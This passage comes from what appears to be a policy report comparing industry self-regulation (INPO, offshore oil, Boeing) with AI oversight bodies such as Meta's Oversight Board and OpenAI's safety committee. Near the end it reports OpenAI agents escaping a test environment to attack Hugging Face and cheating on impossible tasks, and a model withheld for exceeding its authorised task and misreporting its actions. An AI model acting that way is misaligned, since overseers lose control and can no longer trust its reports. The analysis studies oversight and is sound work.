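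INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, reviews records and interviews employees. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The report is confidential, but the chief executives learn each other's grades at an annual meeting, and few of them like to be at the bottom in front of peers who understand what the grade means.

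On paper INPO looks weak. The industry funds it, its directors come from the industry, it does not publish its grades, and it cannot close a plant. Several conditions gave its inspections force anyway:

- Shared fate: an accident at one plant could lead the government to impose costs on every plant, as Three Mile Island had. A careless company was therefore a danger to careful ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.
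- Little competition: most utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost few customers by sharing their methods and mistakes.
- Insurance: the utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.
- A regulator: the NRC can fine a company or order a shutdown if INPO's private warnings fail.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that peer pressure from INPO worked much better after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered a shutdown. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives left.

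The offshore oil industry had some of these conditions after 2010. The Interior Department's suspension of drilling idled every deepwater rig in the Gulf, including those of companies with no connection to the spill, so one company's accident could clearly hurt the others. But oil companies compete for leases and technology, and have more reason than nuclear operators do to keep their methods secret. The National Commission recommended a safety institute like INPO and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. In 2011 the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

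AI developers resemble oil companies more than utilities in that they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A serious accident at one could bring restrictions on all, so each has some reason to care how the others behave. But a peer inspector would also need an insurer or regulator willing to act on a bad grade.

### Did nuclear power become safer?

In 1989, the NRC assessed its own response to the Kemeny Commission's recommendations and reported substantial changes across the agency and the industry. The watchdog group POGO reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1996. After a two-year investigation, it accused the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* of letting significant safety problems fester for years.

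A discovery in 2002 supported some of POGO's criticism. Workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have found the hole, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely to limit the owner's costs. INPO's inspectors had also missed the corrosion.

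Even so, no American plant has had an accident as serious since 1979. Suppose that without any improvement such an accident would happen once every 20 years on average, a 5 percent chance each year. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would then be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so a decade without one would be weak evidence of improvement. The chance of avoiding one for the 47 years to 2026 would be about 9 percent, so the longer record does suggest that something improved. But the assumed rate is based on a single accident, and the record doesn't show how much of any improvement came from INPO, the NRC, or better training and equipment.

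### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA has too few engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this for the 737 MAX, so they had some of the same incentives as the auditors whom factories in Gujarat chose and paid. In early October 2018 a new law encouraged the FAA to delegate more. Later that month a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

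Investigators for the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety concerns and failed to tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary, by contrast, concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was basically sound. These findings do not entirely conflict, since a regulator can follow procedures that leave it badly informed.

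In December 2020 Congress passed a reform law that kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can affect the control of an aircraft. The law also required the FAA to write a rule obliging manufacturers to have safety management systems, like those MMS had wanted from oil companies.

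On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet. Boeing workers had removed the panel's bolts during a repair in the factory, and nobody had put them back. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* blamed Boeing, but found that the FAA had also failed to make the company fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts. Boeing's safety management system was still voluntary, and the FAA did not formally oversee it. The FAA did not finish the rule requiring such systems until April 2024, more than three years after Congress had asked for it.

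The new controls on delegation mostly concerned the approval of designs, and this design was safe as long as workers installed the bolts, so the blowout does not show that those controls failed. Congress had focused on the cause of the crashes and done less about the FAA's inspections of factories, where the next failure occurred.

The FAA then acted with more force, putting more inspectors in Boeing's factory and capping production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The cap was a real constraint because limiting production is very costly for a manufacturer. The FAA says it has "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing. In autumn 2025 it raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft. The FAA said its reviews supported both steps, and they may well have been justified, but the second returned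 some of the checking to Boeing.

### How independence fades

In Japan and the United States, regulators lost independence mainly through open political decisions. Marver Bernstein's life cycle of regulation predicts that an agency will drift towards the industry it regulates as the public loses interest. Governments also change their priorities, and when they want cheaper energy or faster construction, they start to see a regulator's independence as an obstacle.

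The American offshore regulator is the clearest recent example. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order on July 10, 2026, merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration but leaving the revenue office separate. Salazar had divided MMS by a secretary's order, so another secretary could reunite most of it the same way. The National Commission had asked Congress to make the split permanent by statute, which would have made this harder.

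The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger by citing the cost of duplicate managers and computer systems, and notes that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. It adds that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations rather than MMS's organisation. That is a fair account of the immediate causes, but it omits the commission's finding that MMS's mixed duties had weakened the agency. According to the order, the merger should also advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, whereas the commission had wanted to insulate safety staff from pressure to produce more oil.

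Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, denied that the oil industry was behind the merger. According to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), Noe said officials had discussed reunification for years as a way to improve efficiency. Carrigan's work gives this some support, since Congress was considering bills to consolidate oil and gas management before the spill. Former investigators of the old regulator have warned that the merger could harm safety oversight.

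If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, reversing it may change little too, and money and staff may matter more. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that both bureaus had lost scores of employees by April 2026 and that the administration planned to cut the new agency's funding as its work expanded. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an article reposted by Rep. Jared Huffman, found that some members of Congress appeared unfamiliar with the merger plan. In July, senior Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine whether the merger would weaken oversight (Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

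A statute gives more protection than an order, but recent events have tested that protection. The law lets a president remove NRC commissioners, like NTSB members, only for cause. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without stating a cause. He had also ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months, and had told independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review. Trump also dismissed three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order recalls of dangerous goods. The Supreme Court let those dismissals take effect in July 2025 while the litigation continued.

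Supporters of these changes argue that elected leaders should control powerful agencies, and that the NRC had become so cautious that it discouraged reactors that would have reduced pollution. The second argument has had bipartisan support, and in 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Too much caution can harm the public, and a regulator that loses some independence may still do its job well. But regulators have less reason to make unwelcome decisions if they can lose their jobs over them.

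It is too early to tell from accident records whether the offshore merger has made drilling more dangerous. Burgum's order requires the new agency's director to report to the secretary by July 2027 on measures taken to expand and modernise safety inspections. It does not require anyone to publish that report.

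## Advisory councils and board committees set up after AI controversies

A company can usually close an advisory council it set up with a blog post, as Google did in 2019, whereas merging America's offshore oil bureaus took a formal order from a cabinet secretary. Between 2016 and 2025, five technology companies and one city created seven oversight bodies whose terms and records are public enough to compare. Only two of them, Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's council on well-being, followed events in which people were seriously harmed. Staff protests, resignations or public debate prompted three others. DeepMind and Axon set up the remaining two before the controversies that made those bodies known.

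### Google's external council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company's AI helped to analyse drone footage. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The protesters had won their main demand nine months before Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. None of the protest's organisers got a seat on the council, which makes this a case of what Gamson called preemption, where challengers win concessions but not a recognised role.

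Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, set out the council's terms in a blog post. Google had picked the eight members, who would serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times. They would consider difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker offered them no right to see documents, no budget, no power to delay a product and no promise that Google would respond to their advice.

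One member of Google's council, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined the seat within days. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Some also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. On April 4 Google ended the council, which had never met.

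So the council neither constrained Google nor absorbed any critics. Staff protests had changed Google's conduct twice in a year, but that kind of pressure is hard to keep up. In February 2025 Google dropped from its principles the pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. An outside council with the right to publish could have objected, although Google could have ignored it.

### New York's task force

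New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force had a firmer basis, because a statute created it. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed a bill requiring agencies to publish the source code of the algorithms they used to make decisions about residents. The bill met resistance, and the council passed a weaker one. Local Law 49 of 2018 required the mayor to appoint a task force that would recommend how agencies should explain such systems and what they should do for people the systems harm.

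City officials led the task force, and Mayor Bill de Blasio gave other seats to academics and campaigners, some of whom were critics. Meredith Whittaker had opposed Project Maven as a Google employee and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group that had warned about automated decisions in government. Albert Fox Cahn was a civil rights lawyer.

The task force could not compel evidence, and the law let agencies withhold anything that might interfere with policing or expose a company's proprietary information. Members asked for a list of the automated systems the city used and never got one. In April 2019 two of them, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that the task force could not make useful recommendations about systems the city would not describe. Officials later described a few systems.

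The task force's report, published in November 2019, recommends a central structure for managing automated systems, more public education and a process for deciding what agencies should disclose. It does not assess any particular system in depth, which is unsurprising given how little its members had seen. Two weeks later AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a "shadow report" edited by Rashida Richardson, which criticised the city's handling of the process and made far more detailed recommendations. Its contributors were not neutral, since they had wanted a stronger law from the start, but task force members had complained about the missing list months earlier, when they could still hope the city would provide it.

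De Blasio created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer when the official report came out. That office collected the first inventory of agencies' algorithmic tools, covering 2020. Mayor Eric Adams closed the office in January 2022, the same month a new law began requiring agencies to report their tools every year. The city produced roughly the list the task force had asked for, but too late for the task force to use it. Its members' complaints may have contributed to this, but so may the campaigners and council members who had wanted disclosure since 2017.

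The city gave its critics seats without much power, and they kept criticizing it after joining. In Fast Company, Cahn called the exercise a spectacular failure and described officials warning that a broad definition of an automated system would cover calculators and spreadsheets.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind's health panel had no statutory basis, but it saw much more of its operator's work than New York's task force did. According to DeepMind, the panel was already planned when the company launched its health division in February 2016. Two months later, New Scientist revealed how much data the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, was sharing with DeepMind. DeepMind was using the records of about 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. The panel therefore predates the scandal, although much of its early work arose from it.

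DeepMind chose nine reviewers, who were unpaid at first. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, and Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, was a member. The panel did not include Hal Hodson or Julia Powles, the journalist and the academic who did most to expose the hospital deal. The reviewers could question staff, examine contracts, commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense and publish an annual report. They had no veto, and all their access depended on DeepMind's consent.

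DeepMind Health's review panel published its first report in July 2017. A security firm hired by the reviewers found only minor weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, and the reviewers criticised the original agreement with the hospitals as unclear. Two days earlier, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust broke the law in the way it shared patient records with DeepMind. The regulator got the trust to commit to an outside audit and a new privacy assessment, neither of which the reviewers could have obtained. But the regulator's demands applied to the hospitals, while the reviewers could question DeepMind itself about its plans.

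In its second report, in June 2018, DeepMind's review panel pressed the company to explain its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It also closed the panel, saying that a structure designed for a British company did not suit a global one. That reason may have been sincere, but the reviewers lost their role just as the risk they had raised became real.

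### Axon's board and two products

Axon set up its AI ethics board in April 2018, before it had put much AI into its police body cameras. Axon chose and paid the members, who included police officials, technologists, academics and civil liberties advocates. One member was Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor and longtime critic of loosely regulated policing, whose Policing Project supplied staff. The board could publish its own reports but could not stop a product.

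In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and was less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Axon, the largest American supplier of body cameras, agreed and publicly promised not to sell it for the time being, which set the company apart from firms that were selling face recognition to the police. But Axon had no such product on the market, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, also thought the technology was not ready, so the company gave up little when it made the promise.

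Axon followed the advice for about six years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early research and not a product launch. The technology had improved since 2019, which is a reasonable ground for revisiting the question, but by then the board that had given the advice no longer existed.

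Axon's AI ethics board broke up in 2022 over plans for drones carrying Tasers. The company had asked the board about a small police trial, and after about a year of discussion a majority voted against it in May. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, connected to surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed this much larger plan, and its members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Within days Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned.

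The pause is the strongest sign of the members' influence in Axon's record, because the company reversed a plan it had publicly announced only days earlier. The members had objected publicly, and the threat of a mass resignation was real. But gun-violence researchers, civil liberties groups and many others had also attacked the idea, and Smith attributed the pause to the general reaction. Whatever influence the members had came from their ability to embarrass the company, since Axon had already disregarded their vote.

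Axon paused the Taser drone but did not renounce it. It later bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for police and military use, and Smith kept defending the idea of a drone that could stop a gunman without killing anyone. By the end of 2025, Axon had still not put a Taser drone on sale. It had replaced the ethics board with a new advisory council, whose members can't use the threat of resignation as leverage because their predecessors had already used it.

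### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook proposed an independent board in 2018, after United Nations investigators found that the platform had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data. The board counts as an AI oversight body because automated systems make a large share of the company's decisions about posts.

The 2019 charter of Meta's Oversight Board gives it more protection than any of the councils above had. Meta picked the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members, and trustees now make the formal appointments. The trustees can remove a member for breaking a code of conduct but not for a ruling. The board chooses its cases and publishes its reasons, and Meta must reply publicly even to recommendations it rejects. Yoshino and Lemos add that the board is also protected because it judges Meta partly by international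 human rights law, which the company cannot rewrite.

The board's binding rulings on posts are unusually clear evidence of constraint. When the board overturns Meta, the company's original decision shows what it would have done otherwise. But the constraint is limited in scale, because the board has issued just over 200 decisions since it began ruling in January 2021, or roughly 40 a year, while Meta makes decisions about millions of posts.

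The board's 300-plus recommendations could affect far more people, but by the board's count Meta has not even partly adopted about a quarter of them. In 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend the accounts.

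The most serious disputes have been over access to information. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven, including some on whether its design had amplified Trump's posts. It also told the board little about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the programme covered millions of people. The board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and Facebook conceded that its earlier description could have been misleading.

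The board then examined cross-check and in December 2022 made 32 recommendations, 26 of which Meta accepted at least partly. The board did secure changes, but only after it learned what to ask about from a leak by the former employee Frances Haugen. It had the same trouble as the NTSB had with Boeing's fuel-tank study but, unlike the NTSB, had no subpoena power.

Meta can also change its policies without consulting the board, since the charter does not require it to. It did so in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty.

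Funding also puts pressure on Meta's Oversight Board, though more slowly. Meta put $130 million into the board's trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take that money back, but it decides whether to add more, and in 2024 the board's administration laid off staff. No public evidence ties a ruling to budget worries, but a board with only a few years of funding has to consider whether Meta will provide more.

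Few members of Facebook's Oversight Board had campaigned against the company. The closest was Nicolas Suzor, a law professor whose 2019 book was about how platforms govern users without proper rules. Several of the company's harshest opponents stayed outside the board and in 2020 formed a group they called the Real Facebook Oversight Board.

### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. On October 14 the company announced a council of outside researchers and health experts. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company had begun consulting many of them informally earlier that year, so the lawsuit may explain the timing of the announcement better than it explains the consultations. The page describes the members' work on child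 development, technology and mental health, and does not indicate that any had campaigned against the company.

The members' role was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, through regular check-ins and recurring meetings. OpenAI was candid about who decides, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It set out no fixed terms for members, no separate budget, no right to see internal data or to publish, and no duty for the company to reply to their advice. It named one effect of the advice, on the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager appears to be in distress. That change could matter to a frightened parent, but the company had no reason to resist it.

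A harder case arrived the same day. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that Altman gave the staff no notice and suggested that the feature would help growth and revenue. The dispute that followed left a fairly good dated record:

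- October 2025: Altman announces the feature, for release in December.
- January 2026: OpenAI, which has by now missed the December date, briefs the council. The members unanimously oppose the plan. The company has already told them that it will go ahead.
- Early March: OpenAI postpones the launch indefinitely, but says the feature is still coming.
- Late March: the Financial Times reports that the company has shelved it with no release date.
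- September: there is still no date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remain.

The council's members gave two main reasons: users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and minors would find ways to get in. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

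The company's own figures supported the worry about minors. Its age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so at that error rate the system would mistake some 12 million of them for adults. Even if only a small fraction of those had sought erotic conversations, that would have been a very large number of children.

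Advice alone did not change OpenAI's plans in January, when the company had heard the objection and still meant to launch. Other pressures peaked in March. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* mentions concerns among employees and investors, and difficulty training models that had learned to avoid such material. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive. According to Business Today (2026), a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold". The article describes OpenAI as returning to its core products. OpenAI also closed its video generator, Sora, that week, although no council had asked it to.

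Some accounts give the advisers some of the credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists them beside the employees and investors. The advisers may also have influenced those two groups. An employee who opposes a launch is in a stronger position if the company's own experts have unanimously opposed it, and an investor who reads about the "suicide coach" remark can imagine the next lawsuit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research. That fits the council's reasoning particularly well, because understanding emotional dependence might require years of research, while improving age checks would not.

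Most likely, several problems together made the feature unattractive, and the age-check errors and the investors' doubts mattered more than the vote. The vote probably contributed, mostly because it became public. The company had promised no minutes or reports, so the public learned of the vote only from the press.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee acquired its substantial formal powers in stages. The company formed it in May 2024, the same month that two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety. Altman and three other directors led the new committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board (Carrier Management, 2024). It also included several senior employees. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to run the body that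 would check his own decisions. One financial analyst welcomed the committee as a sign that OpenAI was becoming a commercial company, and expected it to help "streamline product development".

Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would receive regular reports on later models. By February 2025, the company said the committee had authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

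Until then OpenAI could have withdrawn that authority whenever it liked. This changed in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure on certain conditions. The terms placed the committee under the nonprofit that controls the company. They include the following:

- The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
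- Its chair may not sit on the company's own board, but may observe that board's meetings.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

Outsiders cannot tell where the committee's authority stops because OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out what the committee may approve or refuse. They do not know, for instance, whether it reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon. The attorneys general's definition of safety and security issues sounds broad. Not For Private Gain, whose members opposed the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that it includes everything the committee's members decide.

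#### Has the committee used its power?

In an interview that Fortune (2025) published that November, Kolter said the committee dealt with mental health as well as catastrophic risks, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back.

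Kolter's testimony is better evidence than most companies' councils can offer. He was under oath, and a formal request by the committee is hard to confuse with a delay the company had already planned. But he did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for short delays. The public learned of the delays only because of a dispute over something else.

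The committee's resources seem thin for this job. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any dedicated staff helping the nonprofit oversee the company. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board in the summer of 2026, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than it appears to, but it fits poorly with the terms OpenAI had agreed to seven months earlier.

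#### The committee in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July tested whether the committee is told about problems in time. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's inquiry, which was separate from the investigation by METR and its partners. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later, after a repair, OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the attack. The committee's wider right to require safeguards might have helped if someone had told it about the warning signs. A power over releases would not have helped, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was testing them. Сизов noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

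A second problem concerned the Preparedness team, whose job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological, cyber and other risks separately. OpenAI says that the team still exists and that these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* lists Preparedness among four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. It dates the closure to just before the Hugging Face attack, but that date does not fit the Financial Times's chronology.

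The change affects the committee whichever description is right. Part-time directors depend on others to tell them how dangerous a model is, and Caputo had already pointed out in 2024 that such a warning must pass through many layers. A single team that tracked every serious risk could give them one overall judgment. Under the new arrangement, Jain, who works for the company, presumably makes that judgment. No public account mentions the committee approving the change or being consulted about it.

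In September, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called. His appointment met one of the attorneys general's conditions, that within a year a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety, and suggests it may have been a public relations move.

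Christiano's public statements have not softened so far. On joining, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three. In November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10 percent and said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The earlier and later forecasts may not describe exactly the same event.

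That is good evidence against quick co-optation, although two months is a short time. Both statements also concern the whole industry, and Christiano described joining as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's own practices. A director may find it much easier to warn about AI in general than to say publicly that this committee approved a particular model it should have stopped.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

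On September 28, 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The committee has the power to make this kind of decision, but that alone does not show that it made this one.

Jain explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users accurately what it had done (The Washington Post, quoted in IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Neither NPR nor Jackson mentions the committee, and no public source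 credits it with the decision.

OpenAI's account of the previous model, *Path to Astra* (2026), also never mentions the committee. It explains in detail why the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, which safeguards it added and why it then considered the model fit for release. It refers throughout to the Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework dates from April 2025 and so does not reflect the committee's power to require safeguards.

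The committee could still have played a part. Kolter's testimony suggests that it often slows a model's release by asking questions, which would leave no formal decision to announce. Staff who expect a difficult final review may also withdraw a weak model before the committee sees it. But the simplest reading of the evidence is that the company's own safety staff tested the model, judged it inadequate and persuaded management.

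The decision constrained OpenAI's business. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic. Some people suspected a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful, but that is less likely because investors had recently been reacting badly to safety news. Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. With so much other pressure on OpenAI, the committee's contribution would be hard to isolate even if the company published the committee's minutes.

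Jackson objects that a private company should not be making such a decision, since it has a strong financial reason to release its best model and its rivals may not show the same restraint. The committee is supposed to address the financial motive, because its members must disregard profit. This would be more convincing if OpenAI said when it had consulted the committee.

### The seven bodies compared

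Critics who joined these bodies generally kept criticising. Members of New York's task force attacked it while still serving, Axon's board resigned in public, and Christiano's warnings have grown more alarming. This sample is small and favours outspoken critics, because no newspaper would have reported a council member privately dropping a planned article. Google's council, DeepMind's panel and OpenAI's well-being council seated few critics, if any, so they add little to the sample.

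Google closed its council, DeepMind closed its panel during a reorganisation, and Axon ignored its board's vote, after which most of the members left. Meta's board and OpenAI's safety committee are harder to remove, because Meta's board has a trust and a charter and OpenAI's committee is backed by two attorneys general. They are also the only two of the five bodies with any kind of veto.

| | Google council | New York task force | DeepMind reviewers | Axon board | Meta Oversight Board | OpenAI well-being council | OpenAI safety committee |
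|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What came before it** | Staff protest | Public debate | Launch of health division | Plans for AI in cameras | Several crises, with serious harm | A death and a lawsuit | Safety leaders' departure |
| **Critics seated** | No protest organisers | Yes | None known | Some | Few | None known | One, from 2026 |
| **1. Appointment** | Google | Mayor | DeepMind | Axon | Trustees; Meta chose the first co-chairs | OpenAI | Nonprofit's board |
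| **2. Money** | No separate budget | City | DeepMind | Axon | Trust that Meta funds | No separate budget | Company must supply resources |
| **3. Evidence** | None promised | Could not compel it | With consent | With consent | On request; Meta has refused some | Company briefings | Regular reports; full terms secret |
| **4. Publication** | Summary by Google | Official report | Own annual reports | Own reports | Own rulings | None promised | Decisions not public |
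| **5. Veto** | No | No | No | No | Individual posts | No | Model releases |
| **6. Duty to reply** | No | No | No | No | Yes, in public | No | None in public |
| **7. Change** | None | Policy office; later an inventory, cause unclear | Small | Face recognition put off about six years; drone paused | Posts, and some policies | Tone of alerts; "adult mode" unproven | Two formal delays, details secret |
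| **8. Critics kept criticising** | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable | Yes; nine members resigned | Board criticises Meta openly | Opposed "adult mode" in private | Yes, after two months |

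## Who got the evidence when AI incidents were investigated

Someone investigating an incident needs the operator's own records, whereas an advisory council can work from company briefings for years. About 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on July 20, about a week after the attack, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

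Three detailed accounts followed. Hugging Face published one on July 29, with code and evidence from its systems. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page post-mortem, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released a 91-page report. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission because the attack had left traces on its servers. But only OpenAI had the full record of the agents' reasoning and actions, so METR and Redwood had to negotiate for it.

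### The terms of the investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. METR describes these terms:

- The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, for a planned two days that eventually became six.
- OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, which may be why Fortune gave the shorter period.
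- The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, and how the agents had acted, reasoned and cooperated.
- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse the data.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms.
- OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies were out of scope.

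Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed in a blog post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable and the answer was useful. The test's developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat. But outsiders had built the test, so this question was also the most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI.

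The agreement left out three other topics from METR's blog post: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to these would have revealed more about OpenAI's decisions. As a result, the investigators examined the agents much more than the company. Anyone asking why OpenAI resumed its tests after the agents crashed a server, for example, has to rely on what OpenAI chooses to explain.

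### How the investigators got more data

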